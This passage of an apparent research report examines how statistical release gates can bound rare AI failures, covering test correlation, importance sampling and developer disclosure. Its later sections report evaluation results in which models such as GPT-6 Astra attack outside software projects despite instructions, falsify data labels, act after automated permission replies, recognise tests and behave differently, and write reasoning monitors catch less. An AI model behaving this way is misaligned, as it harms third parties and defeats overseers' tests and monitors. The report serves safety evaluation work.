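At a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 5,182 tests and keeps fewer than one in ten good candidates. Each extra test adds little new information but can still reject a good candidate.

If the tests are independent, the developer could allow some failures. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 meets the 99% target and keeps almost every good candidate, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36%. If the correlation between tests is 0.3, no rule meets the target with 20 tests. With 80 tests, the only rule that meets it is requiring a perfect score, which rejects 72% of the good candidates.

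ρ is the correlation between hidden scores among good candidates or among bad ones, so a developer can't get it by correlating models' percentage scores on two benchmarks from a leaderboard. Good models tend to do well on most tests and bad ones badly, so benchmark scores across a mixed group can be correlated even if the tests share no blind spots.

Underestimating the correlation ρ can let through many more bad checkpoints. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 checkpoints, of which 10 are good, and requires each to pass 12 tests. If ρ is 0.2, as the team assumes, 94% of the checkpoints that pass are good, with 0.4 bad releases on average. If ρ is actually 0.4, only 62% are good, with 4.3 bad releases on average. For 99% of passing checkpoints to be good, the team would need 22 tests if ρ is 0.2 and 216 if it is 0.4. Adding tests that check for the flaw in different ways would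 probably help more than adding tests of the same kind, because different tests are less likely to miss the same bad checkpoints.

### How the share of good candidates affects trust in a pass

The tests in Pollanen's model need to be so strict because bad candidates outnumber good ones by 100 to 1. If q is the probability that a bad candidate passes and σ the probability that a good one does, the share of passing candidates that are good is

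1/(1 + (bad candidates/good candidates) × q/σ)

In the model, a single test passes a bad candidate with probability q = 0.3 and a good one with probability σ = 0.95. If there are 1,000 bad candidates and 10 good ones, only about 3% of those that pass are good. The share rises to 76% with equal numbers of each, and to 99.7% with 10 bad candidates and 1,000 good ones.

The team's own gate has the same weakness, as the two batches of 100 models in the first section showed. If it tests 1,000 bad models that fail once in 1,000 trials and 10 good ones that fail once in 10,000, only about 13% of the released models will be good. To raise that to 99%, the gate would have to pass bad models no more than 1/9,900 as often as good ones, which would take 10,217 clean trials per model. Only 36% of the good models would then pass. If half the candidates were good, 5,103 clean trials per model would be enough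 to reach 99%, and 60% of the good models would pass.

A developer that automatically produces hundreds of candidates and releases whichever pass may be close to the 100-to-1 case. Outsiders can't judge what a pass from such a developer means unless it discloses how many candidates it tested and how many failed.

Someone still has to estimate what share of the candidates were good. The gate's results aren't enough for this, because the candidates that passed include both good and bad ones. The developer needs earlier models that someone has independently labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

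Pollanen shows how to use such labels to certify a gate without assuming any particular correlation. If a developer wants to choose among 20 possible gates after seeing the validation results, it has to divide its 5% error allowance among 40 bounds, one for bad models and one for good models at each gate. Even if it already knows that the gate passes at least 30% of good models, it would need about 221,000 labelled bad models, none of which passed, to show that 99% of passing models are good in a pool with 100 bad models for every good one. The guarantee would cover only a candidate drawn before testing, not one the developer picked afterwards from those that passed.

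## Can a gate certify rates too low to sample directly?

After 100,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. For a harm such as giving working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, a team might tolerate a rate of only 1 in a billion. Showing that directly at the same confidence would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. If each chat response and its grading cost a tenth of a cent, the test would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. But a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would raise about 300,000 false alarms for people to check. If each trial were instead a ten-minute agent run, the test would take about 57,000 years of machine time.

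Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. If a flight-control system may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, a direct test needs 3 billion flights without a failure, which would take 1,000 copies of the system about 3,400 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods can't establish such low failure rates for software. They also reject two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which project a program's future failure rate from its record as engineers fix its bugs, but these still require far too much testing. The second is to run several separately written versions of a program. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, independently, all three would fail together once in a billion. But experiments can't confirm that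 independence at such low rates, because they would have to measure how often all three versions fail together.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says that Littlewood and Strigini (1993) acknowledge a similar limit for software that needs ultra-high dependability. It adds that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

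A Bayesian prior helps only if it supplies nearly all the evidence. A team with 100,000 clean trials and a target failure rate of 1 in a billion would need a prior equivalent to almost 3 billion more clean trials.

### Sampling the likely failures more often

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The tester draws failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in real use, then gives each failure less weight to compensate.

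Suppose 1% of requests to a chatbot are in a rare dialect. The chatbot fails on 1% of those and never on anything else, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary trials, the team would expect one failure and would see none 37% of the time. If it draws half of its prompts from the dialect instead, it will expect about 50 failures. The dialect is now 50 times as common as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/50:

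estimated failure rate = (50 × 1/50)/10,000 = 1 in 10,000

The standard error is about 14% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 trials to be that precise.

If an input z has probability P(z) in real use and Q(z) in the test, a failure on z gets the weight P(z)/Q(z). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trials. It is unbiased as long as Q gives a nonzero probability to every input that could cause a failure.

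This improves the estimate, but it doesn't improve the upper limit unless the team assumes something about where failures occur. In the example, the team ran only 5,000 prompts outside the dialect. Even if none of them failed, the failure rate there could be as high as 0.06%, six times the overall rate the team is trying to measure. To rule that out, the team has to assume that failures outside the dialect are very rare, or test those prompts as heavily as before.

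### The five-nines study

The team also has to know which inputs are failure-prone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use the cross-entropy method to learn this during the test. They take nine templates for school maths problems, each with blanks for names and numbers, and generate about 100,000 versions of each. The method first draws every value for each blank equally often. After each batch, it makes the values in the problems the model got wrong more likely, moving the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the pattern of failures. After ten batches, it uses the learned probabilities for importance sampling, with 10–50% of the draws still coming from the original distribution.

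The method works when a few values cause most of the failures. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35. The second case had the largest reduction in runs, with the method needing 156 times fewer than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. No other combination of model and template had a reduction of more than about 17 times. With the largest vote sizes (explained below) and 10% of draws from the original distribution, the median reduction across 17 combinations was 4.6 times.

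"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The failure rates quoted in the paper range from 0.025% to 2.6%, so even the lowest is 25 times the five-nines limit. Where a model never failed, Kim and colleagues report an exact binomial upper bound of 0.00053% from a million evaluations. This bound would meet the five-nines standard, but it comes from direct sampling, and the evaluations reused 16 to 40 saved responses per problem instead of generating a new one each time.

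Importance sampling may save much less on safety failures, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work. Their tests count a failure when the majority answer across several responses to a problem is wrong. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves recurring ones, which are easier to predict. When each vote used four responses instead of 16, the saving fell from 156-fold to 1.06-fold. A safety gate has to count every harmful response, including the occasional ones.

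The method also can't shift its sampling toward failures until it finds one. If the failure rate is 1 in a million, ten uniformly sampled batches of 100,000 prompts have a 37% chance of containing no failures. Nobody can list all the ways people might phrase real requests or say how likely each one is, so the team can't calculate the weights for them. It could calculate weights for prompts from its own generator, but the result would be the failure rate on that generator's prompts.

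### When the sampler misses a failure region

Suppose there is also a second kind of request, making up 1 in 10,000 of the total, on which the chatbot always fails. Its true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. The team knows only about the dialect, so it draws 90% of its 10,000 prompts from there and 10% from ordinary traffic. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 ordinary prompts include no requests of the second kind. If so, the team will report a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, with a standard error of only about 10% of that estimate.

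In the remaining tests, a failure of the second kind usually appears once, with a weight of 10, and raises the estimate to about 11 in 10,000. The estimates are right on average, but nine times out of ten the team gets an estimate that looks precise and is too low. If the team had drawn no ordinary prompts, every estimate would be too low.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often tiny language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular next token when given random inputs. They ran the models on more than 4 billion inputs to measure the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall. But when its search finds no input that produces the token, it estimates a rate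 of zero, and a gate that relied on that estimate would pass the model.

The same paper also tests a method that doesn't need to find a failure. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 inputs give more than 4 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

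*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces that assumption with a search in stages. If a tenth of simulated activations reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on for six stages, the estimate is 1 in a million. The estimate depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real activations.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged search did better than the older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to guess too high. A safety gate should prefer overestimates, but a method that tends to overestimate can still guess too low, so its estimates are not upper bounds.

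Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true rates before comparing them, partly because an estimate of zero would have made their error measure infinite. A release team couldn't make this adjustment because it wouldn't know the true rates. Both studies concern single tokens from very small models, so they are weak evidence about whole harmful responses from a large model.

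### A lower bound can fail a model but never pass it

A model's token probabilities can give a provable lower bound on its failure rate on a given prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible responses as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. If it finds two, with probabilities of 3 in a million and 1 in a million, the model's failure rate on that prompt is at least 4 in a million.

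This bound doesn't need a confidence level, because the branches that the search hasn't reached can only add to the total. The search uses the model's activations to decide where to look first. If they are a poor guide, the search finds less and the bound is lower but still valid.

The experiments allowed only 1,000 generated tokens per test. Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so the Clopper–Pearson lower limits were zero, and the upper limits ranged from about 4% to 28%. The tree search gave lower bounds from zero to 1.3 in a million. In the case with the highest lower bound, sampling gave an upper limit of 10%, so the true rate could be anywhere in a 75,000-fold range.

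The bound is reliable only if the judge labels responses correctly. In most of these experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained a word or phrase from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one would count too. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities, which an outsider may not be able to get.

If the team tolerates at most 1 failure in a million on each prompt, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million is enough to block release. A lower bound of 1 in a trillion, or of zero, doesn't justify release, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses. Nazeri and colleagues argue that the harmful responses they found show that the model cannot be certified as safe. That is right if the model must never cause harm, but some of their bounds are below 1 in a trillion trillion, which is too low to fail a model under any realistic tolerable rate.

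In principle, the tester could also use the same tree to get an upper bound on the failure rate, by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. But a response of 100 tokens that each have a 90% probability has a total probability of only about 1 in 38,000. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, the search would have to find harmless responses that together account for more than 99.9999% of the probability, with each one adding that little or less. This might be possible for a prompt that nearly always gets the same short refusal, but not for long and varied answers.

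### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A tester can also extend the pattern in a small test to a much larger number of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate each prompt's probability p of producing a specified harmful output. They get this from the model's token probabilities, so they can detect a risk of 1 in a million without running the prompt a million times. They then convert p into a score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

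score = −log(−log p)

log(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, predicts such a line for the tail of many distributions. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose p is 10^−6 for the worst of 100 prompts and 10^−4 for the worst of 1,000. Since −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%. The forecast rises to 1.7% for 100,000 prompts and 6.5% for a million.

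Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.

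The line-fitting method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A smaller test sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Its average error was only a factor of 1.5, but it could measure only probabilities large enough to detect with 100 to 500 responses per prompt, which makes the forecast easier.

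The result is an estimate with no confidence limit, and it was too low 34% of the time. If a gate passed every model whose forecast was below the tolerable level, and the forecast errors followed the same pattern, a model exactly at that level would pass about a third of the time instead of 5%. The team could require forecasts to be far below the tolerable level, but it would need many past forecasts to determine how far. The method also assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution, which would be false if people adapted their requests to the model's answers.

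SABER, from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecasts what happens when attackers repeat each harmful request many times. It predicts the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, which is pass@k with harm as the success. It assumes that the requests' success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. For large N, the share of requests that never succeed then shrinks in proportion to N^−α. After n attempts per request, the forecast is

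share succeeding in N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share succeeding in n attempts) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.3, the forecast is 80% for 1,000 attempts and 90% for 10,000.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, with 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, mainly because this treats a request that failed all 100 times as one that can never succeed. Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were too low, by up to 6 points.

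These results provide little evidence about rare failures. The true success rates after 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%, and the forecasts extrapolated only tenfold beyond the data. After a test with no successes, the best-fitting Beta distribution puts all its weight at zero, so SABER would forecast no successes at any N. When there are some successes, SABER can produce a confidence interval, but the interval accounts only for sampling noise, not the possibility that the Beta shape is wrong.

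### Adding evidence from outside the test

An upper limit of 1 in a billion therefore has to rest mostly on something other than test results. For some software, engineers can argue that a program has no faults of a certain kind. Suppose a mathematical proof and a careful inspection make them 90% sure of this, and the program then passes 100,000 trials without a failure. The chance of a failure on the next trial is at most about 1 in 2.5 million. This holds whatever the failure rate would be if the engineers are wrong, because a high rate would probably have caused a failure in the test and a low one adds little risk. A uniform prior on the failure rate would give 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 2.5 million figure averages over the engineers' beliefs, so it is not a 95% upper limit.

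This argument doesn't work for a language model that samples without truncation. Such a model gives every token some probability, so no harmful response is impossible. The argument can work for simple code placed around the model. Suppose an AI agent issues refunds, and a few lines of ordinary code block any refund above $100. About 30,000 clean trials would support the claim that the agent attempts a larger refund at most once in 10,000 tasks. If engineers are 99.9% sure that the code is correct, the chance that a task leads to an oversized refund is about

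1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

Butler and Finelli object to multiplying the failure rates of two programs because a hard case may make both fail. But correct code works on every task, so a task that confuses the agent can't make the code fail too. Both figures could still be wrong for the same reason, for example if a misreading of the refund policy shaped both the tests and the code.

The team can't replace the code with a second language model as a monitor, because nobody could be 99.9% sure that the monitor never misses anything. The team would have to multiply the monitor's miss rate by the agent's failure rate, which requires evidence that the two rarely fail on the same tasks. At very low rates, that evidence takes about as many trials to collect as a direct test of the combined system. Simple code can check the size of a refund, but it can't tell whether a page of text contains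 working instructions for a weapon.

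## What do published gates show about deployment?

Before OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely, the model had to pass what the company calls a blocking alignment evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't give a failure rate that would have blocked the model, so outsiders can't tell how strict this gate was or how close Astra came to failing it.

OpenAI defines its threshold for dangerous capabilities in words rather than numbers. A model reaches the Critical level for cyber security if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra reached that level, citing attacks the model completed in testing. A few confirmed successes are enough to show that a model has a capability, so a larger sample would not have changed the conclusion. OpenAI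 still released the model, but had to add safeguards that "robustly prevent" misuse, a standard that doesn't specify how many failures are too many.

A numerical threshold can still be weak if the test is small. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a marketing assistant whose developer applied a 95% safety threshold in 38 test runs, on question banks that grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. Even if all 133 had been safety tests, the gate would have allowed six failures, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after six failures in 133 trials is 8.7%. The gate rejected two versions outright, both because the assistant failed to cite its sources, and would have released both without the citation rule.

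Anthropic's results for harmful requests come with a margin of error. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly 98.76% of the time, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. The table of results omits the number of responses, but the margin gives a clue. If it is a 95% interval from the usual formula, the number is

n = 1.96² × 0.0124 × 0.9876/0.0029² ≈ 5,600

The margins of error for the model's two thinking modes each imply about 2,800 responses, as do those for the older Claude Opus 4. This close match suggests that Anthropic treated all responses as independent. If it collected several responses to each request, the true margins are probably wider.

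Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 99.78% on Anthropic's test of harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the release, calls the test saturated, which may be true for ranking models because there is little room left to improve. For a gate, however, the remaining 0.22% matters because it is more than twice the team's limit of 1 in 1,000. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic finds that the model performs about as well as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which supports release only if Claude Opus 4.8 was acceptable.

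### Exact bounds for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains enough counts to calculate several exact bounds. The largest test used 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one, while a language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes.

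Two outside groups also tested Astra. AISI measured how often the model attacked outside software projects during simulated cybersecurity challenges. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it a simulated research task and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | Trials | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, level 3 or above | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.083% |
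| Coding tasks, level 4 | 0 | 54,218 | 0% | 0.0055% |
| Attacks on outside projects, instructions silent on internet access | 60 | 499 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Attacks on outside projects, instructions explicit | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 1.25% |
| False data labels | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| False data labels, harm explained in the prompt | 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 0.015% |

The upper limits are one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds, which assume independent trials and correct grading. OpenAI published no pass mark for any of these tests.

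On the coding tasks, Astra would meet the team's limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't, because its 73 flags give an upper limit of 0.16%. Astra's margin is thin, though. Staff often give an agent similar tasks, and a design effect of about 3 would raise its upper limit to roughly 0.1%.

If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap as large as 34 flags versus 73 would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. But Astra's misbehaviour may be harder to catch, because the monitor reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have equal amounts of it. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could spot many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, so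 such a large difference in catch rates may be unlikely. Measuring the catch rate separately for each model would settle whether Astra severely misbehaves less often than Sol.

Apollo's 30,000 runs all tested one task, so the upper limit of 0.015% applies only to that task with that prompt. They provide little information about how often Astra would falsify data in other work. Apollo did find a large difference between the models, as GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of the same task. But Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was in a test.

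Several of OpenAI's tests found no failures, but the card's text gives percentages for them without the number of runs. In one, OpenAI planted decoy systems near very difficult hacking tasks. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Zero attacks in 100 runs would put an upper limit of 3.0% on Astra's attack rate, and zero in 1,000 would put it at 0.3%. On the same tasks, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, and a percentage that small requires at least 400 runs. If both figures cover the same runs, the upper limit on the attack rate is at most about 0.75%. OpenAI warns that this test involved only two decoys and doesn't establish that Astra would respect other boundaries.

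### AISI's supply-chain test

A supply-chain attack harms people by compromising software they rely on. AISI built its test after models had carried out such attacks on real projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

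The article doesn't give the number of runs, and the interval depends heavily on it. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The two-sided 95% interval for Astra would then be 17% to 44%. With 140 attacks in 480 runs, it would be 25% to 33%. Even with 48 runs each, a gap that large between the models would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the ranking is fairly secure.

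OpenAI's system card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs, which gives an interval of 9.3% to 15.2% for the attack rate. The whole interval is well below 29.2%, so the two figures probably cover different sets of runs or count attacks differently. A gate would have to specify which figure it uses.

The instructions mattered even more. When AISI stated that the internet was out of bounds, the rate fell from 12.0% to 0.4%. A developer could therefore pass or fail the same model by choosing how carefully to word the task. If real users often forget to mention the internet, the 12.0% rate is the better guide to what they will see. Even the lower rate wouldn't pass a gate with a 1% limit, because two failures in 500 runs give an upper confidence bound of 1.25%.

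Astra often asked for permission before acting and got an automated reply. In 27% of cases it went ahead with only that reply, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automated. A human user who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks, so the measured rate also depends on the simulated user.

### How much do developers disclose?

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, including reports on GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Only one result across the nine documents included exact counts of both failures and trials for a harm that either occurred or didn't. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were related. Kaur calls the review preliminary, but these gaps would prevent an outsider from calculating most of the bounds described in earlier sections. The counts in the GPT-6 Astra card are a clear improvement,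 although many come from outside testers.

Kaur also audited eight widely used test suites. The largest has 2,100 items, fewer than the 2,995 clean trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The table covers four of the suites.

| Suite | Items | 95% upper limit after a clean run | Chance of a clean run at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
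| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

These suites are adequate for common harms, since seven of the eight have enough items to test for a tolerable failure rate of 1%. They are much weaker at comparing models. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference in only 15% to 59% of tests.

Besides size, another problem is that the suites measure different things. XSTest, the smallest suite at 250 items, consists of safe prompts and measures whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and a model could answer them all correctly and still give harmful responses. Kaur put all eight suites on one scale only because developers use them to support the same kind of claim.

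To fix the reporting, Kaur proposes a form that developers would complete for each model and each category of harm. They would report the counts and bounds, the number of responses per prompt, the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, and how the model performs on new types of attack. They would also have to say when a harm is too rare for any feasible test to certify, and what other evidence they are relying on. They could fill in most of the form from data they already have. Kaur also wants developers to register their decision criteria before testing, so that they couldn't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

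AISI has released software that could help with some of this. HiBayES models how trials group together, and optstop keeps testing where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. A release gate's stopping rule must also keep the false-pass probability below its limit, which a stable estimate doesn't guarantee.

### From test prompts to real requests

Even a perfectly reported test puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur proves this with an extreme case. Suppose a model fails on only one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test but almost all of real use. The test will nearly always show no failures, even though the released model will nearly always fail. Adding test prompts cannot rule this out without an assumption that connects the test to real use, which Kaur calls a linking assumption.

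One such assumption has two parts. First, at most a share ε of real requests are of kinds that the test can't produce. Second, each of the other kinds is at most c times as common in real use as in the test. If the model also treats a given request the same way in both settings, then

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test + ε

In the worst case, the model fails on every request the test leaves out, which adds ε to the failure rate. After the team's 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the test failure rate is 0.1%. With c = 10 and ε = 1%, the limit in real use is 10 × 0.1% + 1%, or 2%. Ten times as many clean trials would reduce it only to 1.1%. To get the limit below 0.1%, the team would have to know that fewer than 1 in 1,000 real requests are of a kind it didn't test, and it can learn that only by studying real requests.

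Kaur compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network to compare meanings. The benchmark prompts had similarity scores of 0.18 to 0.19 with each other but only about 0.06 with the real queries.

This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers meant the prompts to resemble attacks, which most users don't attempt. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary queries and still close to real attacks. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur argues that building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

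AISI's supply-chain test has a similar limit. Its designers based the scenario on past incidents, which makes it realistic but means the test can't reveal new kinds of failure. AISI describes finding these as an urgent, unsolved problem.

### When the model recognises the test

The formula for real use also fails if a model behaves differently in what appears to be a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort Apollo reported, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra did so in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting.

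Suppose a model recognises a share a of trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other trials are informative, so after n clean trials the upper limit on its failure rate in real use is about

3/((1 − a) × n)

If a is 50%, the upper limit doubles, and the team can offset this by running twice as many trials. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues described in the first section, GPT-5.2 correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests. If a model recognised the same share of its tests while taking them, the team's 3,000 clean trials would count as only about 33, and the upper limit would be 8.7%.

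That calculation may still be too optimistic. A model might recognise exactly the tests that would otherwise make it misbehave, leaving no informative trials. It might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and then the measured share is too low. Kaur adds that if a model decides once whether it is being tested and then follows a single strategy, all the trials depend on that decision, which limits what can be learned from even a very large test.

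A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only because it correctly believed the targets were fake, the 12.0% rate would overstate the danger to real ones. However, OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models called parts of their environment simulated and then acted against real systems. In AISI's July cyber challenge, described in the first section, agents attacked outsiders on the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* puts the count at 10 runs in 122, which gives an interval of 4.0% to 14.6%, but the count combines several models, so it isn't an estimate for Astra.

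Test recognition seems to be a growing problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. thezvi argues that if tests become more misleading with each model, equal scores mean that safety is getting worse. Equal scores don't prove that safety is getting worse, but they are weaker evidence of equal safety when the newer model recognises more of the tests.

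### Tests drawn from real traffic

Prompts taken from real use reduce both problems, because they resemble real requests and look less like tests. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex tasks, Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%, so the simulation still looked more like a test than real work did. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real version from pairs of real and simulated work. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

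To check whether Astra did better because it recognized that it was being tested, OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned being in a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement didn't come from tasks where a model mentioned the test, though the check can't detect cases where a model recognized the test without mentioning it.

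The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who are unlikely to behave like the public and had little reason to attack the agent. OpenAI therefore treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use. For planning internal use, the 0.063% rate implies about 630 severe flags per million similar tasks.

Prompts from real traffic don't always give realistic failure rates. For its Production Benchmarks, OpenAI chose difficult conversations in which its existing models had responded badly. Testing on these conversations finds failures with fewer trials, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A team that wants to know the average rate needs a random sample of conversations.

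*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, another commentary, objects to broad claims about alignment based on counts from ordinary tasks. The objection is sound for rare, deliberate acts. Zero level-4 flags in 54,218 tasks still allow a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, and a model that planned such an act might wait for an opportunity that routine coding never offers. The objection is weaker against OpenAI's narrower finding that Astra oversteps its permissions less often than Sol in everyday work.

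### Capability tests and real targets

Tests of dangerous capabilities have their own gap between test and deployment. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The 95% lower confidence limits on their success rates are 78% and 76%, respectively.

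Those limits apply to one small network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons the network was easier to attack than a real one. No security staff were watching, some standard protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. But better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have made the models more successful. The test is therefore strong evidence that both models can complete a difficult attack under favourable conditions, but it doesn't measure their success rate against a defended company.

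The cost helps explain why such tests are small. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, the 299 runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% would cost about $50,000 and take 192 days of machine time. A capability gate needs fewer runs if the model succeeds, but a developer who wants to show that the model almost never succeeds needs that many.

### Gates as one layer of protection

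OpenAI combines testing with other safeguards. It calls the model's own alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. After testing Astra, it gave staff restricted access, then made the model more widely available to them as a coding agent. For the public release, it added monitoring to all use of the model with tools. On this view, a gate doesn't have to prove that severe failures are extremely rare, because later layers will stop some of the remaining failures.

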